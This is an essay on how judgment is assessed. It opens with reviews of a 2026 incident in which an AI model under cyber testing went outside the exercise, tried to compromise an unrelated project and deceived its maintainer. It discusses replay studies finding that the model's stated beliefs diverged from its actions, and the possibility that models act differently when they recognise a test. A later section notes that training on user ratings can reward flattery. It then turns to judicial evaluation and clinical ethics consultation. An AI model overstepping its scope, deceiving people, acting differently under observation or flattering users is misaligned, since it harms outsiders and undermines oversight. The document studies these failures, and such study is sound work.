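In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The testers had allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to compromise an unrelated software project and deceived its maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm.

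During that run, the model had written that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, it calls for a different response than if the model would have gone ahead knowing the maintainer was real. The record couldn't show which was true, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI as unsure when the model "understood it was taking real world action".

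Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. The researchers produced a summary from just before the model's harmful submission and added up to 16 pieces of information, each indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

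After about four additions on average, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions, so a simple factual mistake can't fully explain what it did.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. AISI finds those three concerning, but the other 22 matter too, because the direct prohibition worked far better than evidence of harm. With only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%. A user would normally put such a prohibition in the instructions, where the model might follow it more reliably than in a summary of its own work.

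The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on which question the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had answered that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap.

The starting point probably mattered as well, because Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model when it was about to act, after it had done a lot of work towards the attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which covers both organisations' October reviews, reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks but that attacks already under way almost never stopped. The AISI result is therefore better evidence of whether the model would stop than of whether it would have started. The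 edited summaries were also a little odd, because the work they described had been done by a model that treated the maintainer as a target. In at least one replay, the model noted in its reasoning that the old text and the new contradicted each other.

### Hindsight and luck in the AI reviews

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than any other model compared, and every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task shapes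 the conclusion.

That interpretation is plausible, but the researchers already knew that the maintainer was real. A poor argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true, so hindsight may have made the pattern look more one-sided than it was.

Anthropic found a way to reduce this problem in its September 2026 review of four other incidents. It gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from one incident, without the work that led to them. The fresh copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than the model had been during the incident. This comparison doesn't rely on a researcher's sense of what should have been obvious. It is similar to giving a hospital reviewer a single test result without the rest of the file.

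The September review also shows how replays can separate judgment from luck. An internal research model had broken into outside systems but stopped as soon as it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that incident, it kept attacking in most runs. The original stop may therefore have been luck, though someone reading only that record might have credited it to good judgment. Hospitals can't make this check because they see each decision only once.

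Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't identify from the replays what in the model's training had caused the behaviour, because they lacked information about that training. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, but could not verify that either reflected how the models reached their decisions. In July, Anthropic had said that its models attacked real targets in the other incidents because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written.

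The replays also couldn't show why newer models behaved better. In a separate AISI test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested. Adding facts about the maintainer to the summary doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a model can suspect a test whatever the summary contains.

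AISI and Anthropic used different methods, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. But they discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two reviewers working separately. AISI is now sharing the transcripts with METR, an outside evaluation organisation, for an independent review. METR will know what happened and what the first two reviewers concluded before it begins.

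## How judges are evaluated

Hospital reviewers find it hard to ignore how a case ended. Judicial performance evaluation is meant to avoid this problem by leaving the review of rulings to the appeal courts. Kalil explains that judges would have a reason to make popular rulings if they expected better marks for them.

Running a hearing still takes a lot of judgment about the particular situation. Suppose a tenant without a lawyer is telling the court a long, irrelevant story. The judge has a few seconds to decide whether to stop her, because other people are waiting, or let her finish, because otherwise she may leave feeling that nobody listened.

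### From survey to ballot in Utah

In Utah, the governor appoints judges from a shortlist, and voters later decide whether each one stays. A judge faces the first vote more than three years after appointment and another every six years, or every ten for the state supreme court. Judges run unopposed, so voters have no rival candidate to tell them about a judge's weaknesses, and the state publishes an evaluation instead.

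At first, a council of twelve judges and one lawyer ran Utah's evaluations, relying mainly on a survey of lawyers. In 2008 the legislature gave the job to a new commission with many more members who weren't judges. *Judicial Performance Evaluation in Utah* (Gill and Oganesyan, 2015) describes how the new system worked in 2012 and 2014.

In an online survey, lawyers, court staff and jurors rated the judge from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (outstanding) on statements about, for example, being prepared and treating everyone with equal respect.

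At least four trained volunteers also watched each judge in court without announcing their visits. They looked for procedural fairness, which means that people get a chance to speak and the judge is neutral, respectful and trustworthy, whoever wins. A volunteer without legal training can tell whether a judge explained a ruling on evidence, even if they can't tell whether the ruling was correct. The programme then sorted the volunteers' comments into widely shared themes, minority views and oddities, and recorded all three, which preserved minority views that an average score would have hidden.

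The commission compared the survey results with a minimum standard. In 2012 a judge needed at least 3.0 on 80% of the questions, and in 2014 at least 3.6 in every category. The commission started from the presumption that a judge who met the standard should stay, and then voted on what to recommend to the public.

Keeping rulings out of the survey was difficult. The 2012 version asked whether the judge "makes sound rulings" and whether the judge's sentences fitted the offences. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could hardly answer the second question without thinking about the sentences particular defendants had received. The 2014 version dropped both questions.

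### Why reversal rates mislead

Kalil advises against measuring a judge's legal skill by how often appeal courts overturn their rulings, although the measure looks objective. Appeal courts overturn rulings for many reasons, some of which don't reflect badly on the judge. To use the figure fairly, evaluators would have to read each appeal decision and compare the judge with others doing similar work, and few programmes have the resources to do this.

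A judge's reversal rate can also be based on very few appeals. *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?* (2011), a study of judges in Clark County, Nevada, reports that about 0.4% of the state's cases went to appeal in 2009. At that rate, a judge who decided 1,000 cases would have about four appeals, and a single reversal would change the judge's reversal rate by 25 percentage points. Appeals are much more common in many other places, but the losing side still chooses which rulings to challenge, so the appealed cases aren't a fair sample of the judge's work.

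Alaska publishes reversal rates alongside comparison figures. Kalil would rather have evaluators read a reversed opinion and the appeal court's explanation to see whether the reversal points to a real weakness. Reading both is more informative than a percentage, but it raises the hospital reviewer's problem again, because the evaluator already knows that a higher court disagreed.

### How little the surveys distinguish

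None of the judges evaluated in Utah in 2012 and 2014 fell below the minimum standard, and the commission recommended that voters keep all of them. Only 8% of survey respondents thought the judge they were rating should leave office.

Gill and Oganesyan checked whether the survey measured separate qualities. They sorted its questions into the five categories that the American Bar Association recommends: legal ability, integrity and impartiality, communication, professionalism and temperament, and administrative capacity. If respondents judged these qualities separately, their answers to two questions about legal ability should have matched each other better than they matched answers about temperament. They didn't, which points to a strong halo effect.

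The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from the judge's experience, law school and press coverage, and could explain very little of the variation. They took this as further evidence that the surveys don't detect relevant differences. This evidence is weaker than the overlap between categories, because a law school's prestige is a poor predictor of how someone runs a hearing decades later, and respondents may have been right to ignore it.

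High marks don't prove that a programme is failing, either. Colorado's commissions recommended against keeping a judge in only 17 of the 1,176 evaluations they had carried out by 2012. Kalil argues that a careful appointment process should produce mostly good judges, and that judges who learn of a coming bad report often leave before the vote. Such departures can explain only a limited part of the high marks. In 2024, 116 Colorado judges stood for retention and the commissions evaluated four more who did not. Even if all four were avoiding a bad report, they were only about 3% of the judges evaluated.

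A lenient programme could still help identify very poor judges, but it isn't clear what would lead a commission to recommend against keeping one. *Implicit Gender Bias in State-Sponsored Judicial Performance Evaluations* (Gill and Retzl, 2013) describes a Colorado county judge whom about 38% of the lawyers surveyed had criticised, mostly for demeanour. The commission recommended keeping the judge anyway. It may have had good reasons, since it also had access to interviews, written decisions and observations. But Colorado's commissions had no set procedure for weighing these sources, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the recommendation was justified.

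### Lower scores for women and minority judges

The *Las Vegas Review-Journal* newspaper polled local lawyers every two years on whether they would keep each judge. *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?* analysed the polls from 1998 to 2008, which covered 95 judges, 33 of them women and five from racial minorities. On average, 74% of the lawyers rating a judge wanted to keep that judge. The average for women was more than ten percentage points lower than for men.

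To test whether the women scored lower because they were worse judges, the study controlled for reversal rates, disciplinary records, public scandals, experience, law school and whether the judge had first reached the bench by appointment. The gap didn't shrink. With these factors equal, women scored 11.27 points lower than men, and minority judges scored more than 14 points lower than white judges. Judges linked to a public scandal scored 5.65 points lower than other judges, about half the gap between women and men.

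The figure for minority judges is based on only five people, so it could easily be far off. The figure for women is more reliable, but none of the controls measures patience or clarity in court, and a real difference in either could explain part of the gap. The newspaper also took lawyers' word that they had dealt with the judges they rated.

Colorado's official survey showed a much smaller gap. Gill and Retzl found that between 2002 and 2012, the share of lawyers who wanted to keep a judge was about three percentage points lower for female judges than for male judges, in both trial and appeal courts. They didn't control for reversal rates or disciplinary records, so it is harder to tell how much of this gap was due to bias. They also suspected that the commissions treated women more harshly than men with similar survey scores. The evidence for that is thin, because the commissions recommended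 keeping the judge in at least 614 of the 623 evaluations.

In Utah, Gill and Oganesyan found that female judges scored slightly lower than male judges on communication, administration, and professionalism and temperament. When respondents chose adjectives, they more often called men knowledgeable and intelligent, but also arrogant and dismissive. They more often called women attentive, patient and receptive.

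Knowlton and Reddick reached a milder conclusion in *Leveling the Playing Field*, a 2012 IAALS study of four states with long-running programmes. Judges there generally received high marks, though women and minority judges scored lower in a few areas. Gill (2014), however, argued in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Performance Evaluations* that lawyers' surveys remain biased even when they follow the American Bar Association's guidelines.

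The size of the problem therefore seems to depend on the survey. Earlier IAALS research, which Kalil cites, found stronger bias in states that survey only lawyers. That can't fully explain the difference between Nevada and Colorado, since both gaps come from lawyers' answers. Local attitudes, the wording of the questions and the different controls could all have contributed.

Psychology experiments suggest one way such gaps could arise. Elek and Rottman (2014), in *Methodologies for Measuring Judicial Performance*, describe a study in which people compared a man and a woman applying to be police chief. One applicant had street experience and the other had formal education. Participants tended to decide that whichever qualification the man had was more important.

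This is a particular danger when assessing situated judgment, because nobody has fixed in advance how much each quality counts. A rater can change the weights to suit the person being rated without noticing or breaking any rule. For example, a lawyer who answers only "keep" or "don't keep" can value firmness in one judge and call it rudeness in another.

Elek and Rottman add that almost all the research on race and gender bias in evaluations of judges comes from the United States, although many other countries evaluate judges too.

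### Whether lawyers reward agreement

Raters can also mark judges down for their politics. Miles (2015), in *Do Attorney Surveys Measure Judicial Performance or Respondent Ideology?*, examined online ratings of judges. Criminal defence lawyers, who are likely to hold progressive views, wrote a disproportionate share of the ratings. Judges appointed by Republicans received lower average scores, especially if they were women or from minorities, even after Miles controlled for background and performance.

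The written comments showed the same pattern. Respondents complained about conservative tendencies more often than liberal ones, and only the complaints about conservative tendencies were associated with much lower scores.

People who choose to post ratings online may hold stronger views than lawyers who answer an official survey, so the effect could be smaller in state programmes. Its direction may also depend on who responds. If most of a site's users were prosecutors, they might give liberal judges the lower ratings instead.

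Colorado's survey shows why it is hard to tell whether a lawyer's low rating reflects disagreement with a judge or a fair complaint. The survey asked lawyers whether each trial judge leaned towards the prosecution or the defence. In Gill and Retzl's model, a judge whom every lawyer saw as leaning the same way would score 15 points lower than a judge with no net lean. Lawyers are right to mark down a judge who really is partial. But a defence lawyer who has just lost three cases may see partiality in rulings that a prosecutor considers legally correct.

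### Who answers, and what judges can learn from it

In 2008 a Las Vegas newspaper invited 4,237 lawyers to rate judges, and 799 (18.9%) did. Each judge still received 202 ratings on average, so the sample wasn't tiny. A low response rate is most misleading when the people who respond differ from those who don't.

Suppose 200 lawyers have appeared before a judge and 20 of them are unhappy. If 60% of the unhappy lawyers answer the survey but only 15% of the others do, 12 unhappy lawyers and 27 others respond. The survey shows 31% of lawyers unhappy when the true figure is 10%. Surveying ten times as many lawyers would give the same 31%, but the result would look more precise.

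Many judges believe that unhappy people are the most likely to respond to surveys evaluating them. *National Perspectives on Judicial Performance Evaluation* (Kalil, Cornett and Swearingen, 2024) reports a survey of judges in eight states, conducted in the winter of 2021–22, in which judges in several of those states said this. This is their opinion, and the results from Utah and Colorado don't suggest that angry respondents dominate. The survey of judges is open to the same bias, since only 36.7% of those invited completed it, and only 6.7% did in Massachusetts.

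About two-thirds of the judges were satisfied with their state's process, yet 59% had specific concerns about it. They also rated the usefulness of different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback from | Judges who found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Jurors | 94.5% |
| Court staff | 90.6% |
| Courtroom observers | 86.6% |
| Lawyers | 83.9% |
| Witnesses | 75.2% |
| Litigants | 72.6% |
| Public hearings | 44.0% |

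Jurors, staff and observers neither win nor lose the case, which may make their feedback more trustworthy and also more favorable. In Utah, lawyers rated judges more harshly than other respondents did, especially on legal ability.

Lawyers want their comments on judges to be anonymous because they fear that a judge they have criticised will take revenge in a later case. But a judge who reads that she was "dismissive" can't tell whether the comment came from someone who appears before her every week or from someone who lost once. One judge compared interpreting such comments to "chasing ghosts". Anonymity also makes abuse easier. Another judge reported seeing lawyers agree to submit similar complaints so that a fellow judge would receive a bad recommendation.

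Courtroom observers avoid some of this because they have no stake in the result. However, judges may behave better when they know someone is watching. Utah's unannounced visits reduce this problem, although judges can easily spot a stranger taking notes in a nearly empty courtroom. A few hours in court may also be unrepresentative. Elek and Rottman warn that observers can fall back on stereotypes if their criteria are vague. Some judges in the eight-state survey complained that observers didn't understand court procedure well enough to comment on it.

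### Which remedies have been tested

Kalil's recommendations draw on that survey and on meetings with judges, lawyers and programme staff. She advises states to use surveys alongside written decisions, case-management data and observation. Questions should cover behaviour that respondents have seen, such as whether the judge started on time, and each group should answer only questions about things it can know. For example, lawyers can comment on a judge's legal knowledge, and litigants on how easy the process was to follow.

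To address the problem of anonymity, she suggests telling judges what kinds of lawyers responded, but only as group totals. At least two people should observe each judge on separate days, or watch remotely or on video so that the judge is less likely to perform for them. Judges should be able to challenge errors before a report comes out, and add a statement if the commission rejects their objections.

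The survey redesign has the best evidence behind it. The National Center for State Courts, a research organisation for US courts, built a new survey for Illinois with concrete questions about behaviour. Before giving any ratings, respondents were asked to recall specific things the judge had done. On a similar form from IAALS, respondents list what the judge did well, and the notes are then discarded. Recalling actual events first is meant to make raters rely less on a general impression or a stereotype.

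Elek and Rottman, who work for the National Center, report that 55–65% of invited lawyers completed the Illinois survey, compared with about 20% in some other programmes. Reminders were associated with a 25-percentage-point rise in the response rate. Scores for male and female judges did not differ significantly. The researchers had not yet tested for differences by race.

These results are encouraging, but Illinois changed many things at once, so nobody can say which changes helped. A non-significant difference may also mean there were too few judges to detect a small gap like Colorado's. And Illinois gave the results to judges confidentially, to help them improve, so lawyers might answer differently if their ratings could end a judge's career.

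Missouri's experience suggests that a longer questionnaire does not necessarily make evaluations of judges fairer. In 2004 the state's bar association revised its survey of lawyers and expanded the rating categories from 5 to 16. According to *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?*, the gaps in ratings by gender and race grew. Unless added questions change what raters think about, a biased impression can affect more of their answers.

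The evidence for the other remedies is weaker. States have tried to raise response rates with QR codes and requests in the courthouse, with mixed results. Some states report fewer abusive comments after warning respondents that staff would remove such comments. Kalil cites no trial of giving lawyers implicit-bias training before they fill in the survey, or of sending two observers instead of one.

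Questions about specific behaviour, like any checklist, can also miss mistakes that aren't on the list. One of Kalil's examples is whether the judge made eye contact, which is easy to observe and leaves less room for stereotypes. But a judge could make eye contact with the tenant, stay polite and start on time, and still cut her off just before she mentioned the fact that mattered. Someone who read the decision or watched the hearing might notice that mistake, but rewording the survey probably wouldn't help to catch it.

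### When users rate an AI system

Someone rating a chatbot's advice is in much the same position as a litigant rating a judge. Both can say whether they understood the advice or ruling and felt their concerns received attention, but they are not well placed to say whether it was right.

Suppose the daughter in the ventilator case asks a chatbot what to do and gets two answers. The first relies on what her father told her four years ago. In the second, the chatbot asks what he meant when he told his doctor last winter that he would want every chance. The second is better advice, but she may well prefer the first because it matches her own view, in which case her rating would reward flattery.

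This bias could do more harm with AI systems than with judges. A ruling that pleases one party in a court case usually displeases another, so surveying both would cancel out some of the bias. But often the only person who rates a chatbot's answer is the one who asked for it. Developers can also train a model on users' ratings, and if users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model will tend to agree with them more.

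Judges face a milder form of this pressure. In a 1998 survey that Gill and Oganesyan describe, only 5.9% of Utah judges said that evaluations affected their sentencing, though judges who felt swayed might not admit it.

Developers could easily copy the courts' practice of asking people only about what they can observe. The daughter could say whether the chatbot's answer was clear and whether it asked about missing facts, while an ethicist assessed the advice. A developer could also show the same answer to a relative who wanted treatment to continue, which would restore some of the balance that a courtroom gets from having opposing sides.

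## How clinical ethics consultants are assessed

Ethics consultants give assessors far fewer cases to work with than judges do. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed a random sample of general hospitals from 2017 to 2018, found that the median ethics service handled three cases a year, though one reported 750. Among hospitals with an active service, 19.1% had a formal process for evaluating it with data on its consultations, down from 28.0% in 2000.

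Much of that evaluation is light. About a quarter of the hospitals that described their process relied entirely on the service's own members discussing past cases, while 14.1% mentioned a review by an outside ethics expert and 7.6% mentioned surveying the people involved. Half of major teaching hospitals evaluated their service, but none of the hospitals with fewer than 100 beds did, and a service that sees one or two patients a year has few cases to analyse.

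In the ventilator case, the ethicist would read the medical record, talk to the daughter and the team, perhaps bring them together, and then write a note. The note may recommend one course of action or describe a range of acceptable ones. On average, services do the first in 46.3% of cases and the second in 49.6%. An assessor can examine the note, a portfolio of the ethicist's work, the conversation (real or simulated), or what happened to the patient. Yoon, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating assessment tools of the quality of clinical ethics consultations*, reviewed 104 articles and described existing assessments as piecemeal.

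### Rating the written record

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, has plenty of notes to examine. Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation* reports that its consultation software, in use since 2008, holds more than 18,000 cases. In 2016 a VA team, Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, presented a method for rating such records, known as ECQAT. The rater considers four elements, shown here with examples from the ventilator case:

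- **Ethics question:** whether the note identifies the conflict, such as whether the man's remark about machines amounts to refusing this treatment.
- **Consultation-specific information:** the facts that bear on the question, including both remarks and the chance of recovery.
- **Ethical analysis:** how those facts and the relevant principles support or count against each option.
- **Conclusions or recommendations:** what the ethicist advises.

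The rater gives the record as a whole one of four levels, from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong), instead of adding up points for the four elements. Levels 3 and 4 count as acceptable. This makes ECQAT an overall rating with some structure, so a rater can give an ethicist full credit for seeing that the case depends on one remark.

Raters had trouble agreeing on which of the four levels to assign. The bioethicist David Magnus, in *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, an editorial published alongside the ECQAT paper, gives an inter-rater reliability of 43% for the four levels, which he calls poor, and 74% for pass or fail, which he calls reasonable. He doesn't say how the percentages were calculated.

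If the agreement figures are the share of records on which two raters matched, chance explains much of the improvement from four levels to pass or fail. Raters who spread their marks evenly would match by chance 25% of the time on four levels and 50% of the time on two. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be 0.24 for four levels and 0.48 for pass or fail. If each rater passed 80% of the records, kappa for pass or fail would be only 0.19.

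Magnus thought the VA's experience showed that training helps. Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues tested this in *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation* (2018). Twenty-eight ethics consultants took a six-session online course, rating one or two records at each session and discussing them with the teachers. The consultants' ratings moved closer to scores that experts had already set, but only a minority reached the target of matching at least 80% of those scores.

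The participants were better at telling acceptable records from unacceptable ones than at choosing the exact level. They were also more accurate on records the experts had rated strong or poor, perhaps partly because a rater can miss the top or bottom level in only one direction. The course covered at most 12 records, so a couple of mismatches could keep a fairly good rater below 80%. A mismatch may also reflect a defensible difference in weighting, as with any reference panel. A hospital could still reasonably use ECQAT to find its worst notes, but not to decide which of two decent consultants is better.

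A good note can also follow a bad consultation. The ethicist might have talked over the daughter for an hour and then written a clear, balanced analysis. If the ethicist never learned that there was a son abroad, the note won't mention him, and the rater can't tell that he was left out. Some consultations can't be reviewed from the patient's medical record at all. Fox and colleagues found that 19.3% were never documented there, although most services also kept their own files.

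### Portfolios and the pass line

A portfolio covers more of a consultant's work than a single note. An ASBH task force proposed using one as the first of two stages of assessment. According to The Hastings Center's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2013), the portfolio would include the candidate's philosophy of clinical ethics, letters of evaluation and discussions of cases. It was meant to show that the candidate could work independently on a wide range of problems. Candidates who passed this stage would take an oral examination based partly on their portfolio.

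*A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (Fins, Kodish and colleagues, 2016) tested the first stage on 23 portfolios and found it feasible, with a reasonably wide spread of scores. An assessment needs some spread to be useful, as Utah's uniformly good reports on judges showed. But scores could also differ because some candidates write better than others or some readers are stricter.

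Magnus objected to the task force's decision to set a pass line at this stage. The oral examination could have been used to check whether candidates with weak portfolios also did badly in person. But candidates who had just been told they had failed were unlikely to volunteer for it, and without them nobody would learn whether good consultants had failed the portfolio review. He also noted that the pilot's raters had received inconsistent training.

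The task force had reason to hurry. Joseph Fins, who set it up when he was ASBH's president, said in *ASBH to address lack of national standard for ethics consultation* that leaving consultants unassessed was untenable and called it "a patient safety issue". Magnus agreed that consultations can be a matter of life and death. But all 23 candidates in the pilot could have gone on to the oral stage before the pass line was set, which would have delayed certification only a little.

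### What a multiple-choice examination can show

The profession adopted a multiple-choice examination instead. Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues report in *Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination* that 138 candidates took the first one in November 2018. By June 2023, 779 people held the certificate, according to Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program*. That is under 3% of the more than 27,000 people who do clinical ethics consultation in the United States.

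ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* says the certificate endorses a consultant's knowledge of key concepts and affirms "basic competence". This is a sensible claim for a multiple-choice test. In the hospitals that Fox and colleagues surveyed, 41.3% of the people doing consultations had learned without formal supervision, and only 8.0% had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. An ethicist who wrongly tells the daughter that the law forbids stopping treatment can do serious harm, and a question on the test can catch that mistake.

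ASBH also says that certified consultants demonstrate that they can analyse ethical questions to resolve conflicts, but the evidence for this is weaker. Frush and Curlin describe an objection by the bioethicist Andrea Thornton that candidates can memorise the facts without being skilled in practical ethical reasoning or having the honesty that the job requires. *Developing novel tools for bioethics education* adds that a limited number of questions can't connect what candidates have learned with how a consultation is conducted.

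Each question needs a best answer that the examiners can defend, so the format also favours questions on which experts agree, the kind that writers of script concordance tests drop. The examination therefore leaves out much of the disagreement that leads hospitals to call an ethicist.

The third edition of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation* sets out the skills, knowledge and personal attributes that consultants need, with quality indicators that a service can use to find its own weaknesses. This gives hospitals a common list of what to look for, but someone still has to judge whether a particular consultation met the standards.

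*Measuring Quality in Ethics Consultation* (Bliss, Oppenlander and colleagues, 2016) lists the four aspects of quality named in the second edition: ethicality, the satisfaction of those involved, resolution of the conflict, and education. A consultation can do well on some of these and badly on others. If the ethicist persuades everyone to accept the daughter's account without asking about last winter, the conflict is over and the family may be grateful, but the advice was careless.

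### Scoring the conversation

Simulated consultations let assessors observe what a written consultation note leaves out. Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric* divides a consultation meeting into small steps, such as asking everyone to introduce themselves, finding out the medical facts and following up on unclear answers. The rater marks each step as done, not done or done incorrectly.

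Wasson, Adams and colleagues, in *What Is the Minimal Competency for a Clinical Ethics Consult Simulation?*, explain how a committee set the pass mark for one end-of-life case. Members watched the video and estimated the probability that a minimally competent consultant would answer each of 31 items correctly. The estimates averaged 80%, or 24.8 points, and the committee set the pass mark at 24.

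The pass mark applies to users of a training website who score an actor's performance on video. Passing shows that they can recognise good and bad technique, but does not show that they could handle the meeting themselves. Wasson and colleagues say that applying the pass mark to live training needs further study.

One ACES item also gives consultants credit for explaining, when someone misunderstands their role, that it is "facilitative and informative, not directive". This scoring favors one side of the dispute over directive advice. A consultant trained to Frush and Curlin's standard might lose the point if she described her role honestly.

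### Trials that count days in intensive care

Researchers can avoid judging the advice by measuring what happens to patients. Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the best-known trial in 2003. They studied 551 adults in intensive care at seven US hospitals, all patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values, and randomly assigned 278 to an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. Death rates were the same in both groups, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which supported the study, and 87% of the staff, patients and relatives found the consultations helpful.

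The main difference was among patients who died before leaving hospital. Nanavaty, in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, gives these averages:

| Days | Consultation | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| In intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| On a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Receiving artificial nutrition or hydration | 7.36 | 8.38 |

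All but the last difference were statistically significant. Schneiderman and colleagues concluded that consultations had reduced treatment that was unlikely to benefit the patient.

The equal death rates are some reassurance that consultants weren't talking families into giving up on patients who would have recovered, but they don't show that the advice was right for those who died. If the man on the ventilator wanted every chance, stopping treatment early would be wrong even if he would have died anyway, yet it would improve the trial's results. A consultant could do very well on this measure by nudging every dying patient's family towards stopping, without asking what any of the patients had wanted.

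The definition of "nonbeneficial" treatment makes this worse by building outcome bias into the measure. In a later trial, which Schneiderman co-wrote, the term meant life-sustaining treatment for patients who spent at least five days in intensive care and didn't survive to leave hospital. Two more weeks on the ventilator would therefore count as nonbeneficial if the man died but not if he recovered, even though the decision to try was the same.

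Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013) found no benefit in that later trial, *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*. They assigned 384 patients at a San Francisco hospital either to usual care or to an ethicist who became involved after five days in intensive care, before anyone had reported a conflict. Among those who died, both groups spent 11 days in intensive care, and neither costs nor time on a ventilator differed significantly. Only 108 patients died, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. An ethicist may also have little to change when nobody disagrees. In a small Taiwanese trial, *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, doctors or nurses had requested help for 62 patients, and consultation shortened stays without changing survival.

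Shorter stays may not depend on the ethical advice. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* pooled a broader set of trials on helping relatives make decisions for critically ill patients. Among patients who died, this help shortened intensive care stays by about two days, again with no overall effect on mortality. Perhaps families mainly need someone to sit down with them and explain what is happening.

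Cochrane's *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?*, a systematic review with searches up to 2018, found only four randomised trials, with 1,165 patients, and rated the certainty of their evidence as very low. None directly measured the reviewers' main outcomes, which included patients' involvement in decisions and their quality of life. In the one trial of proactive consultation that reported satisfaction with care, more doctors and nurses were satisfied when consultation was provided (86.1%, against 81.4% without it), but fewer patients and relatives were (74.8%, against 83.6%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but a survey of staff alone would have missed the lower satisfaction among patients and relatives.

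*Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022), a review of 48 studies, suggests a better basis for choosing outcomes. An outcome is easier to defend if it fits the patient's lasting values or prevents a harm that both patients and clinicians want to avoid. This would work well for Mr. French, who has made his wishes known. For the 71-year-old man, assessors would first have to settle what his lasting values were, which is the question the ethicist was called in to answer.

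### Fair process or sound advice

Frush and Curlin think the profession has been measuring the wrong thing. They argue that ethics consultants once made moral judgments and now mostly manage disagreements, so that "practical reason gives way to reliability, reproducibility, and patient autonomy." They draw on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that a practice such as medicine has an aim that sets its standards of excellence. Doctors aim at health. If consultants aim only to help people reach a decision they believe is right for them, any freely made decision counts as a success, and nobody can say what an excellent consultant does better than a mediocre one.

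So the directive counsel they call for would aim at the patient's health, meaning the good working of the body as a whole, while respecting the patient's right to refuse.

The best argument for the procedural view starts with the fact that patients don't choose their ethicist. The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt, whom Frush and Curlin discuss, argued that expertise about right and wrong is an illusion in a society without a shared morality. Even someone who finds that too strong might worry about the daughter. She is exhausted, and an ethicist who tells her "I think you should stop" speaks with the hospital's authority. If the ethicist working the following week would have told her to continue, her father's treatment depends on who was on duty, which makes reproducibility seem more a matter of fairness than of bureaucracy.

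A good process can also improve the decision. *Key Insights and Priorities for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Honan, Heesters and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop for practising ethicists in Canada. A common view there was that good processes lead to good outcomes. Participants wanted consultants to include everyone with a stake in the case and to stop senior staff from dominating. In the ventilator case, that might mean including the son abroad or the nurse who has spent three weeks at the bedside. But the workshop also found that ethicists disagree about which outcomes matter most, and until they agree, the participants' belief that good processes lead to good outcomes will be hard to test.

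Practice seems less neutral than Frush and Curlin suggest. Fox and colleagues found that consultants recommended a single best course in about 46% of cases in both 2000 and 2018, while the share of cases in which they made no specific recommendation fell from 13% to 4.1%. Some of those recommendations may simply have applied the law or a patient's clear wishes, so they don't prove that consultants were exercising moral judgment. Still, consultants do not seem to have stopped giving advice. Reliability has not become dominant either, since ECQAT raters often disagreed and few hospitals evaluate their service at all.

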